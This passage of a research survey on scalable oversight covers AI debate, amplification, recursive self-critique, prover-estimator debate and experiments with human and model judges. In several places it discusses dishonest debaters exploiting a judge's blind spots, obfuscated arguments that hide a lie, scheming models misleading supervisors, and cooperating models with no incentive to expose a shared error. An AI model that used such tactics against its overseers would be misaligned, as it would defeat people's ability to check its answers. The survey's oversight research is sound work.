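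Some questions may not split usefully. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the parts may still need judgments on which experts disagree, though splitting helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) instead proposes leaving the task whole and having experts in different fields rule out wrong answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists two open questions: which tasks split usefully, and how to preserve the purpose of oversight when they do.

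A weak helper can also advise on the whole answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revised. They then trained the stronger model to respond without the criticism as it had with it, and report that it improved over successive rounds. But they kept only criticisms that led to correct revisions, which again requires known answers.

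Before this training, Jin and colleagues compared revised answers with the same number of unaided answers. This comparison favours criticism, because each revised answer needs two calls to the strong model and each unaided answer needs one. With the number of calls made equal, results on a set of hard science questions were mixed. Eight revised answers included a correct one 86.4% of the time, against 83.8% for sixteen unaided answers, but four revised answers did so 77.3% of the time, against 81.3% for eight unaided ones. On a test of following instructions, criticism was ahead at every number of calls compared.

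### Recursive self-critique

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judging a critique is easier than judging the original answer. A first-level critic reads two answers to a question and gives a verdict. A second-level critic reads two such critiques along with the answers, and the process can continue to higher levels. Critics can reject both sides or accept an answer that both share, and nobody gains from another's mistake.

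In the main experiment, 32 graduates worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Producing one second-level critique takes two answers, two critiques and the final critique, so Wen and colleagues compared such critiques with votes that took about the same total effort. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One answer | Vote over answers | Vote over critiques | Second-level critique |
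|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Voting also produces most of the improvement over a single answer. The second-level critique does better than a vote over answers on all five tasks, but on three of them it beats a vote on first-level critiques by less than one question in 64. Wen and colleagues tried a third level on two tasks, and it did better than the matched votes on both, by about four points in English and three in mathematics.

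People then judged the work of AI models that outperformed them on the questions. On harder mathematics, people alone scored 43.8% and the larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 63.3%. People who read the model's answers scored 68.8%, and those who also read its critiques scored 70.3%, but the score fell to 65.6% with another level of critique. The experiment compared these scores only with the model's own accuracy at the previous level. Without a matched vote, it is unclear how much the critiques contributed.

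When models did all the judging, further levels of critique brought little improvement. Qwen2.5-14B judged correctly 98.4% of the time after reading two correct answers, 55.5% after one correct and one wrong, and 1.1% after two wrong ones. It mostly accepted whatever the answers agreed on, so further critiques could rarely correct a shared mistake. These models are small by 2026 standards, and newer ones may be better critics. Wen and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these verdicts.

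### Benefits available without debate

Several benefits that Hubinger claimed for the combined procedure do not need an opponent. Imitative amplification already aims at HCH and needs no rule for when to stop a debate. Approval can guide M where imitation would lead it to make the wrong mistakes, and it can reward ideas that H would not have had. A reward from another task can also guide M, if that task is close enough to the work the developer cares about.

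Amp(M) can inspect M with transparency tools and penalise signs of deception. H can also ask a copy of M to look for errors in an answer, but with pure imitation training, the copy learns only to search as well as Amp(M) does. Approval-based training would reward the copy for objections that H likes, whether or not they expose an error. Debate makes the objector's reward depend on defeating the answer, and in theory lets a limited judge settle deeper questions than amplification can.

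## What theory says an opponent adds

Irving and colleagues made the theoretical case for an opponent by replacing the human judge with an algorithm with limited time. They asked which questions the algorithm could decide with help from models that have unlimited computing power and play optimally.

### From one statement to a debate

The judge must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, it can decide only questions it can solve in that time. If one model may give it a statement, it can also confirm answers that have a short, easily checked proof, such as a working attack on the hospital program. Complexity theorists call the class of problems with such proofs NP.

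Let J be the judge's procedure, q the question and x the model's statement. With one model, the judge can decide whether there is an x for which J(q, x) accepts. If an opponent may answer with a statement y, the judge can decide whether there is an x such that J(q, x, y) accepts for every y. The judge only has to check one reply, because an optimal opponent would find a y that makes J reject if one existed.

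Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. Some of these problems may take extremely long, because a computer with n bits of memory can pass through 2ⁿ different states before repeating one. Irving and colleagues' proof is short because an older theorem already shows that every PSPACE problem can be written in this alternating form.

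### One path through a tree of claims

Suppose the hospital program has 1,024 functions and the question is how many of them accept data from outside. Repeatedly splitting the functions in half gives a binary tree of depth 10, with one function at each leaf. Working alone, the judge would have to read every function to check an answer.

In a debate, one model defends an answer and the other challenges it. The defender answers 36, but the true number is 37. The rules require it to give a number for each half of the program, and it says 20 and 16. The first number is right, but the second should be 17, so the challenger picks the second half. The defender then has to split its 16 between two quarters of the program, and at least one of those numbers must be wrong. After ten splits, they reach a single function, and the defender's claim about it is false. The judge has checked ten additions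 and read one function. If the defender had answered 37, it could have told the truth at every split, and every path would have ended at a true claim.

This saving depends on the defender committing to totals that the challenger can dispute. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simpler game in which debaters can only reveal individual facts, one each per round, to a judge who draws the correct conclusions from them. If the answer depends on at most N facts, N rounds are enough, because either debater can reveal all of them. Shorter debates can fail. For example, if the question is whether an odd number of 21 switches are on, and each is equally likely to be on or off, ten rounds reveal only 20 switches and leave the judge with a 50% chance of being right, however well the debaters play. If the defender had to state a total for each half,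 and the challenger disputed one of them each time, five splits would narrow the dispute to a single switch.

### What amplification reaches

Amplification can also decide any problem in PSPACE under comparable assumptions, namely that the human takes only polynomial time on each question, the copies of the model answer perfectly, and the tree of sub-questions has polynomial depth. Irving and colleagues point out that this matches a second definition of PSPACE, based on recursion instead of games. An opponent therefore lets a judge decide more problems than it could with one model's statement, but basic debate can't decide more than amplification can.

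Barnes suggested an extra rule, known as cross-examination, that lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. This rule extends debate to a class of problems called NEXP, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). NEXP contains problems whose proofs may be exponentially long, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger than PSPACE.

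Debate's 1,024-to-1 saving in human work is relative to a supervisor who checks everything, not to a distilled model. People working through the whole tree of 1,024 functions would have to answer 1,024 questions about single functions and do 1,023 additions. Once a distilled model can count the functions in each half, the human only has to add two replies. But amplification requires the model to learn the lower levels first, and its errors there can compound.

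### An adversarial questioner

Irving and colleagues divide amplification into three roles. An Answerer answers questions, a Questioner proposes sub-questions, and a Checker combines the replies. The Answerer corresponds to one debater in debate, and the Checker to the judge. The Questioner has no exact counterpart, because it learns by imitating people's sub-questions, whereas the second debater gets a reward for defeating the first.

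When there are many options, a shallow debate can handle a choice that requires a much deeper amplification tree. Suppose someone wants the best of 1,024 holiday destinations and can compare any two. In a debate, the first model names Alaska. If Bali is better, the second model names Bali, and the judge makes one comparison. Amplification needs a knockout tournament of ten levels, since each question compares only two candidates.

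The advantage disappears if the developer trains the Questioner adversarially, rewarding it for sub-questions that help the Checker find inconsistencies in the Answerer's replies. When the Answerer says Alaska, this Questioner learns to ask immediately how Alaska compares with Bali. The advantage came from the reward for finding the best alternative, and a Questioner can be given that reward without having to defend an answer of its own. But this Questioner is still the Answerer's opponent, so the change does not show that amplification can do as well without an opponent.

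Training debaters on statements people provide can also make debate more like amplification, and it resembles the imitation term in Hubinger's combined procedure. Irving and colleagues stress that the equivalence is far from exact. Debate gives feedback on a whole game, while amplification gives feedback on each step.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the example with 1,024 functions, the challenger had to know the correct number for each half. The 2018 theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can work these numbers out. Real models may recognize that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error.

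*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and others, 2025) illustrates the obfuscated arguments problem with an example from Barnes. A very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither can tell which.

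If the challenger guesses, it will probably pick a range where the claim is true and lose. The lie took almost no effort, while refuting it would require solving a problem that may be intractable, contrary to the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a binary tree of depth 10 with one false leaf, a challenger that guesses at every split finds the error once in 1,024 debates on average, so training would rarely reward it for being right.

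Barnes's earlier experiments had produced obfuscated arguments without anyone intending to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that obfuscation also affects amplification. Theorists since 2018 have therefore tried to limit how much computation an honest player needs.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2023 repair is to make the defender write out its whole argument. In outline, the protocol works like this:

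1. The defender records every step of its reasoning, in enough detail that a patient person could check all of it.
2. The challenger accepts the argument or points to one faulty step.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it depends on human judgment.

The challenger can repeat the steps one by one, so it no longer has to search for a hidden error. The false claim about the prime number also fails. Ruling out every possible factor would take an impossibly long argument, and if the defender writes out the quick test instead, the challenger can find the mistake in the arithmetic.

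Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the method doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge need only limited computation. For a calculation that takes T steps and uses S units of memory, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T and the judge's as S log T. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. The honest side can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The guarantee also holds for people whose judgments vary at random.

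But a complete argument that people could check has to exist, and the models have to be able to write it. For the hospital program, the defender would have to explain how and why every part works, whereas a recursive debate needs to examine only the part in dispute. The developer also keeps running the challenger after training and trusts an answer only if the challenger finds no flaw, while Irving and colleagues could take the opening answer alone.

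An opponent is not strictly necessary for questions with an exact mathematical definition. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem shows that a single powerful model can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, if the judge can question it. Such methods use an exact description of the calculation, so they can fail when some steps depend on human judgment. People can give a verdict without being able to write down the rule behind it. In the cases that Brown-Cohen and colleagues study, making two models compete restores an efficient check. Competition may not be the only way to do so, since *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites guarantees against dishonesty for single-model protocols.

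### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 repair keeps the recursive structure but no longer asks the challenger to find the flaw. One model, the prover, gives the answer and splits it into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. After the prover's answer and the estimator's first probability, each round has four steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low.
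2. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them.
3. The rules compare what the new probabilities imply about the claim with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if they differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction.
4. The prover picks a sub-claim, and the next round starts from there.

In the last round, a person's judgment takes the place of the new probabilities. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

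When the prover claims that none of the ten ranges contains a factor, the estimator can assign each range a 10% chance of containing one. The prover picks a range, but it can't locate the factor either. The range probably contains none, so the estimator's probability is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the probability will be off by about one point. Because the prover's reward depends on the size of the estimator's error, hiding the flaw gains it very little.

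For an honest prover to succeed, it must be able to answer all the sub-questions correctly, and the argument must be stable. Let ε be the largest probability that any one sub-claim is wrong. An argument has stability ρ if the chance that the conclusion changes is never more than ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to have the opposite result. If that quarter were chosen at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is 4.

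An honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ is the stability and d is the depth of the debate. A prover that is often wrong earns less on average against a suitable estimator. Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, compared with q^d when a challenger guesses among q sub-claims at each level. With 12 sub-claims per level, two levels and a stability of 4, training needs about 16 debates instead of 144.

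The saving disappears for a binary tree in which every function has to be safe. If each half has a 1% chance of being unsafe, and the two are never unsafe together, the whole program has a 2% chance of being unsafe. This makes ρ equal to 2, the same as the number of sub-claims, so the protocol still needs around 1,024 debates at depth 10. Wider splits can give a larger saving, but they make the estimator harder to build. The upper bound on its size grows faster than 8^q, which is about 69 billion for q = 12 sub-claims, though a practical estimator might be far smaller.

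An honest prover can lose if it has only unstable arguments, even when they are correct. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, because one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such proofs with software and keeping their protocol for questions that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The guarantee against false answers does not require stability, so instability does not help a dishonest prover.

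The original theorem defined stability incorrectly, using conditional probabilities. A July 2026 revision corrects this by limiting changes in each sub-claim's own probability instead. The corrected guarantee is still an average over many questions, so it does not mean that the judge picks the right side every time. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one. It constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, which nobody could compute in a reasonable time.

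### How much of a debate the judge must check

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. If a circuit (a network of simple logical operations) of depth d can answer a yes-or-no question, the judge needs to inspect at most d + 1 bits. In the binary tree of functions, that means 11 bits, ten to follow the debaters' choices and one for the function at the end.

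For a circuit with s operations, the bound is log₂(s) + 3 bits. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other names one that is wrong. The judge reads the name, which takes log₂(s) bits, then checks the result and its two inputs, which are the other 3 bits. This method needs 13 bits for the tree of functions, slightly more than the first method, but far fewer bits than the first method for a long chain of operations.

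Debates that need only a logarithmic number of bits can decide every problem in PSPACE, even if the judge also gets fixed advice for each question length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the figure at about 20 bits for an input of one million bits. Any question whose answer depends on the whole input needs at least that many, and some need more. A bound based on circuit size gives 23 bits for a circuit with a million operations and 43 for one with a trillion.

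These figures measure only what the judge reads. One debater may have to write out a million results, and the theory assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Reading a bit also takes much less work than making a human judgment, since deciding whether a function is safe may require reading all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not know whether the logarithmic bound holds when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge is a language model whose workings they cannot see.

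### When the judge makes mistakes

A debate that examines a single leaf depends heavily on the judge being right about that leaf. An opponent is useful because it can lead the judge to the one leaf that matters, but the same ability makes a single blind spot dangerous. Suppose the judge reads 1,023 functions correctly but always misreads one other. A random spot check would almost never land on that function, but a dishonest challenger that knows about it can steer every debate there and win. If the question is whether most functions check their inputs, amplification can still give the right answer because it adds up the results for all of them, whereas a debate can be decided by the misread function alone.

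*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models the person as a source of random answers, so repeating a question enough times can remove the noise. Handling systematic errors requires assuming that people are not wrong too often, but it does not require knowing which questions they get wrong. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked how to decide what error rate to allow.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris and colleagues showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested diverse juries as a remedy. Jurors with different blind spots would be harder to fool together. Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. With a weighted vote among human judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, but no method significantly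 improved the accuracy of groups of language models. When panels of similar judges discussed the case, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. In diverse panels, a minority with the wrong answer gave way more often.

This is some evidence that diversity matters. But Carro and colleagues did not train the debaters against any jury, so their experiment cannot show whether diversity would prevent judge hacking.

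### From optimal play to training

Most of these theorems assume that the debaters play well, but training may not teach them to. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They also acknowledge that nearly optimal play might be less honest than optimal play.

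Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long reading passages. The prover and the estimator began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and larger language models judged the final sub-claims. Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train the prover, and they trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' verdicts.

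Neither the estimator nor the prover improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities were often close to 50% even though it could see the passage. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Its sub-claims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Models with three and eight billion parameters also did not improve steadily. The largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

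Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium do not guarantee that models can learn the right behaviour. They think the failures are structural but do not refute the theory. However, the small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts could also explain the failures. The rewards also differed from those in the theorem, since the estimator learned to predict accurately instead of playing a zero-sum game against the prover. The experiment used the 2025 version of the protocol and did not include deliberately obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou planned comparisons with direct answering and ordinary debate but report no results from training either one. Their study shows that this version of the protocol was hard to train, but not whether the opponent helped or hurt.

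The theorems show that, with optimal opponents, a small check by the judge can replace a very large one, and that honest players can sometimes win without much more computation than dishonest ones. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models find the errors that matter, whether real arguments are stable enough, and whether the judge is right about the claims that debaters choose to contest. None of these theorems predicts how much a policy trained by debate would outperform one trained with a single critique or a majority vote on ordinary questions with equal computation.

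## Debate against one-sided advice and unaided judging

The early experiments mostly compared debate with baselines in which a judge worked alone or was advised by a single consultant. How useful debate looks depends heavily on the baseline and on who chooses the answer the consultant defends.

### The comparison conditions

In most of these experiments, a weaker judge chooses between two answers to a question, one of which is correct. In the simplest baseline, the judge reads the question and both answers and picks one without help from a stronger model. Any procedure that scores below this baseline has made the judge less accurate.

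In assigned consultancy, the experimenter picks the answer that the stronger model defends, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran every question twice, once with the stronger model defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one. Their study involved no training and came two years before the debate training experiments by Kenton's group.

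Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to defend, with open debate, where one debater defends the answer it prefers and its opponent must defend the other.

### How assigning sides changes the score

Let c be the share of questions on which the consultant defends the right answer. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a right answer from the consultant, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then:

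judge accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − b)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. If the experimenter assigns sides evenly, the consultant argues for the right answer half the time (c = 0.5), and the judge is right 60% of the time. When the model that Kenton and colleagues used could choose its side, it chose the right answer on 84% of questions without a hidden text. With c at 0.84, the same judge is right 80% of the time, although it is just as easy to fool. If the judge is right 70% of the time without advice, advice looks harmful when the experimenter assigns the sides and helpful when the consultant chooses.

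Suppose also that in a debate this judge picks the right side 70% of the time, whichever debater defends it. Debate's accuracy is then ten percentage points higher than assigned consultancy's and ten points lower than open consultancy's. But the judge rejects 70% of wrong answers in a debate, compared with only 30% with a consultant.

When c is 0.5, the formula simplifies to (1 + a − b) / 2, so the score depends only on a − b, the gap between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. If a developer used the verdicts as rewards, this gap would be the average extra reward for giving a right answer. In the example it is 0.2 with a consultant and 0.4 with a debate. So although assigned consultancy gives a poor estimate of how often advice would mislead a judge in ordinary use, its score does reflect how strongly training would reward right answers over wrong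 ones.

Even that measurement is slightly inaccurate. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse when a consultant argued for a wrong answer it would have chosen itself than they did with assigned wrong answers in general. They suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, so its judge is also more likely to get them wrong.

### Who should choose the side

Kenton and colleagues assigned sides to imitate a worst case of training on human feedback, in which people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Assigning right and wrong sides equally often also lets an experimenter study both cases equally well. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 post by Elasky and colleagues, defended adversarial tests. He had worked on earlier debate experiments and accepted that open consultancy was in some ways more realistic, but he thought that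 without an adversarial setting researchers were only testing ways to help a grader.

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argues that a developer can let a model choose its answer even if the model might be scheming (misleading its supervisors on purpose), as long as the developer trains it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. The model picks a side and defends it, an evaluator estimates how likely that side is to be right, and the estimate becomes the model's reward.

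To see why this might work, suppose the judge gives the best case for the right answer a probability of 80% and the best case for the wrong answer 65%. In assigned consultancy, the judge accepts whichever case it reads, so it is right half the time. In open consultancy, the model gets more reward for defending the right answer, so training pushes it to do so. A scheming model that kept defending the wrong answer would lose reward. The judge only has to find the right case more convincing than the wrong one, even if it would accept either one alone. After training, the developer can take the model's answer.

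Akbir Khan, who led one of the 2024 debate experiments, objected that non-experts have great difficulty telling truth from lies when they hear only one side. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a consultancy judge might accept either. A judge who reads both must choose between them. In the example above, the evaluator might give both cases 80% when read separately. Training would then give the model no incentive to argue for the truth, even if the truth would easily win a direct comparison.

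How often this happens depends on the task, and finding out requires training consultants to be convincing, which Kenton and colleagues did not do. Their open consultancy results use only the assigned runs in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. These results therefore describe a consultant that argues for its own answer, which is easier to supervise than the kind Roger has in mind.

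### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate before human judges, with one turn each in one study and two in another. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and judges were then more accurate with debate than with one-sided advice, called consultancy. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate had this advantage with skilled human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

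Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that judges were more accurate with debate between models than with consultancy or no help. The debaters, based on GPT-4-Turbo, read a science fiction story that the judge could not see. For every argument, the model wrote sixteen drafts and the researchers selected a persuasive one. People judged more accurately than models under every procedure. Quanta Magazine reports that model judges were 76% accurate with persuasive debaters and 54% accurate in tests without debate.

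Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with more persuasive consultants and became less accurate as a result. When consultants argue for right and wrong answers equally often, a judge doesn't become more accurate by agreeing with them more often across the board. Its accuracy falls if its agreement with wrong answers rises more than its agreement with right ones.

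### Hidden and visible evidence

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They used four judges and nine tasks, with 128 questions from each task. The debaters and consultants were always Gemini Pro 1.5.

On three of the tasks, the answer was in an article that the judge could not read, and the debaters could quote from it. Debate made three of the four judges more accurate than either consultancy or working alone. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than alone. But all four judges were most accurate when they read the article themselves, without a debate.

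Five other tasks covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and none had a hidden article. Debate again beat assigned consultancy, but its advantage over unaided judging mostly disappeared. With debate, GPT-3.5 did better than it did unaided, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse, but it was no weaker than the debaters, which were copies of it. On the remaining task, which included images, debate and unaided judging did not differ significantly.

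These results support the warning from Elasky and colleagues that debaters may help mainly by quoting evidence the judge has not seen. If a reviewer of the hospital program has not opened most of the files, an opponent can help just by finding the right lines. A reviewer who has read the files but cannot tell whether they are safe needs a good argument, and the evidence that debate helps in that case is much weaker. Elasky and colleagues did find gains when the judge could see the evidence, but only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

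When the stronger model chose its own answer, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate on the hidden articles. On the other tasks, the two were about equal for the strongest judge, while weaker judges did better with a consultant. Judges were slightly more likely to accept a right answer from a consultant, but far more likely to catch a wrong one in a debate. The overall averages don't show this difference, which matters for training.

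### Human judges with prior beliefs

Carro and colleagues ran the most recent large study of human judges, which NeurIPS accepted in 2026. It tested single judges as well as the juries. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

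Each participant chose a statement, read one debate about it and then chose again. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. The five experiments involved 507 people, but the main comparison includes only 92 who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant. The consultant defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% among those who had a consultant. The increase was statistically significant and the fall was not. In the debate group, 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched the other way. In the consultancy group, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. People changed their minds more often after talking to a consultant, but their accuracy did not improve. Their average confidence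 still rose from 57% to 73%, compared with a rise from 58% to 68% after a debate.

The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group, and random variation could explain a nine-point difference in final scores between groups of this size. The direction in which people changed their minds is stronger evidence. The consultant was also assigned a side to argue, so a person who believed everything it said would score about 50%, close to the consultancy group's score. If the consultant had been free to choose its side, trusting it might have worked well.

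Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit carried over by giving another 89 people a debate and then asking them about a different statement on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, nearly the same as those who answered the question under debate, but not significantly better than guessing.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which people often have strong views. Carro and colleagues report larger gains for human judges than in that study, but their judges also started with lower accuracy.

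### Model judges on the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to model judges. The table shows the percentage of correct choices six of these judges made when the researchers had not told them to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
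| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell with a consultant, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate had no clear advantage over one-sided advice for this judge.

The researchers also instructed some judges to start from a true or false general belief. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, and that of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, because gains among copies that began with the true belief and losses among copies that began with the false one nearly cancelled out. With a consultant, both groups moved towards the middle. These results are hard to interpret, because the judges were told both to adopt a viewpoint and to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A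 judge that kept its false belief may only have been following the first half of the instructions.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge does not have. The participants knew little about the topics, while the model judges had probably been trained on the relevant facts. This fits the results on hidden texts, where a model judge cannot have the answer in advance. The gap in ability between judge and debaters may matter too. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters' level to gain much from their arguments, while Gemma may be too weak to assess them. The experiment did not vary this gap on its own, and the researchers treat the explanation as tentative. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them.

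### Letting the experts change their minds

In the debates described so far, one side always has to defend the wrong answer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026, presented at ICML), Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested what happens if the models can concede.

Two strong models first answered difficult multiple-choice questions independently. The researchers kept 620 cases in which the models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the two models shared the goal of finding the right answer, and each turn went as follows:

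1. Each model reads the other's last argument and identifies the crux, the specific premise or step on which they disagree.
2. It reconsiders how confident it is in each answer.
3. It keeps its own answer or adopts the other model's, and explains why.

The exchange ended when the models agreed or after five turns. A weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then read the transcript and gave the final answer.

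On average, the judges were right 19.6% of the time alone, 49.2% after debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. The difference between 19.6% and 49.2% overstates what debate contributed, because an unaided judge had to consider every option, while a judge reading a debate knew which two answers the experts favoured. Since one of the two was always right, choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. These weak judges apparently learned nothing from the arguments on average, though results varied between question sets. They did better, at 57.0%, when they read separate cases from two experts who never interacted.

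Disagreement resolution did not improve the judge's own judgment either. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Final accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on which expert conceded. Always trusting the more accurate expert would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the full procedure did.

The advantage over debate also varied with the models, at 21.3 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking and 4.3 points for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers gave transcripts from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to stronger judges, debate led by about three points. Judges seem to benefit from hearing both sides to the end if they can follow the argument, and otherwise to do better when the experts settle the matter themselves.

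Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model could defeat either procedure. But the risk of dishonesty is a main reason to use an opposing model. Two models rewarded whenever the judge accepts their agreed answer would have no incentive to expose an error they share. The experiment supports the claim that forcing capable, cooperative models to defend wrong answers wastes information more than it supports the claim that developers do not need an opposing model.

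### Checking a model that is usually right

People who oversee a capable model will usually know that it is right more often than not, so simply believing it is a strong strategy. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation. They first reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues, who had found that people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the original gain may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and trusting the model when they did not. That strategy will stop helping once models know everything their supervisors know.

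In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The questions were chosen so that a GPT model's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants gave an answer, talked to the model and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's initial answer.

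Before the conversation, half of the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers, in effect a one-turn debate. These participants scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned analysis found no overall benefit. An unplanned analysis found that the arguments made people more accurate when the model's initial answer was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had seen the same pattern with model judges, though those judges also became somewhat less accurate when the initial answer was right.

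In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for a suggested 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. People with the list were right on 73% of questions and people without it on 74%, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. The research also made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

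This second experiment had no opponent, and the model that wrote the list gained nothing if a reader found an error, so its failure is not evidence against debate. It does show that it can be hard to do better than simply trusting the model. An experiment on debate should therefore report how well the judge would have done by always agreeing with the model. Recchia also contributed to *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which examines the limits of debate itself.

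### From judging answers to training a policy

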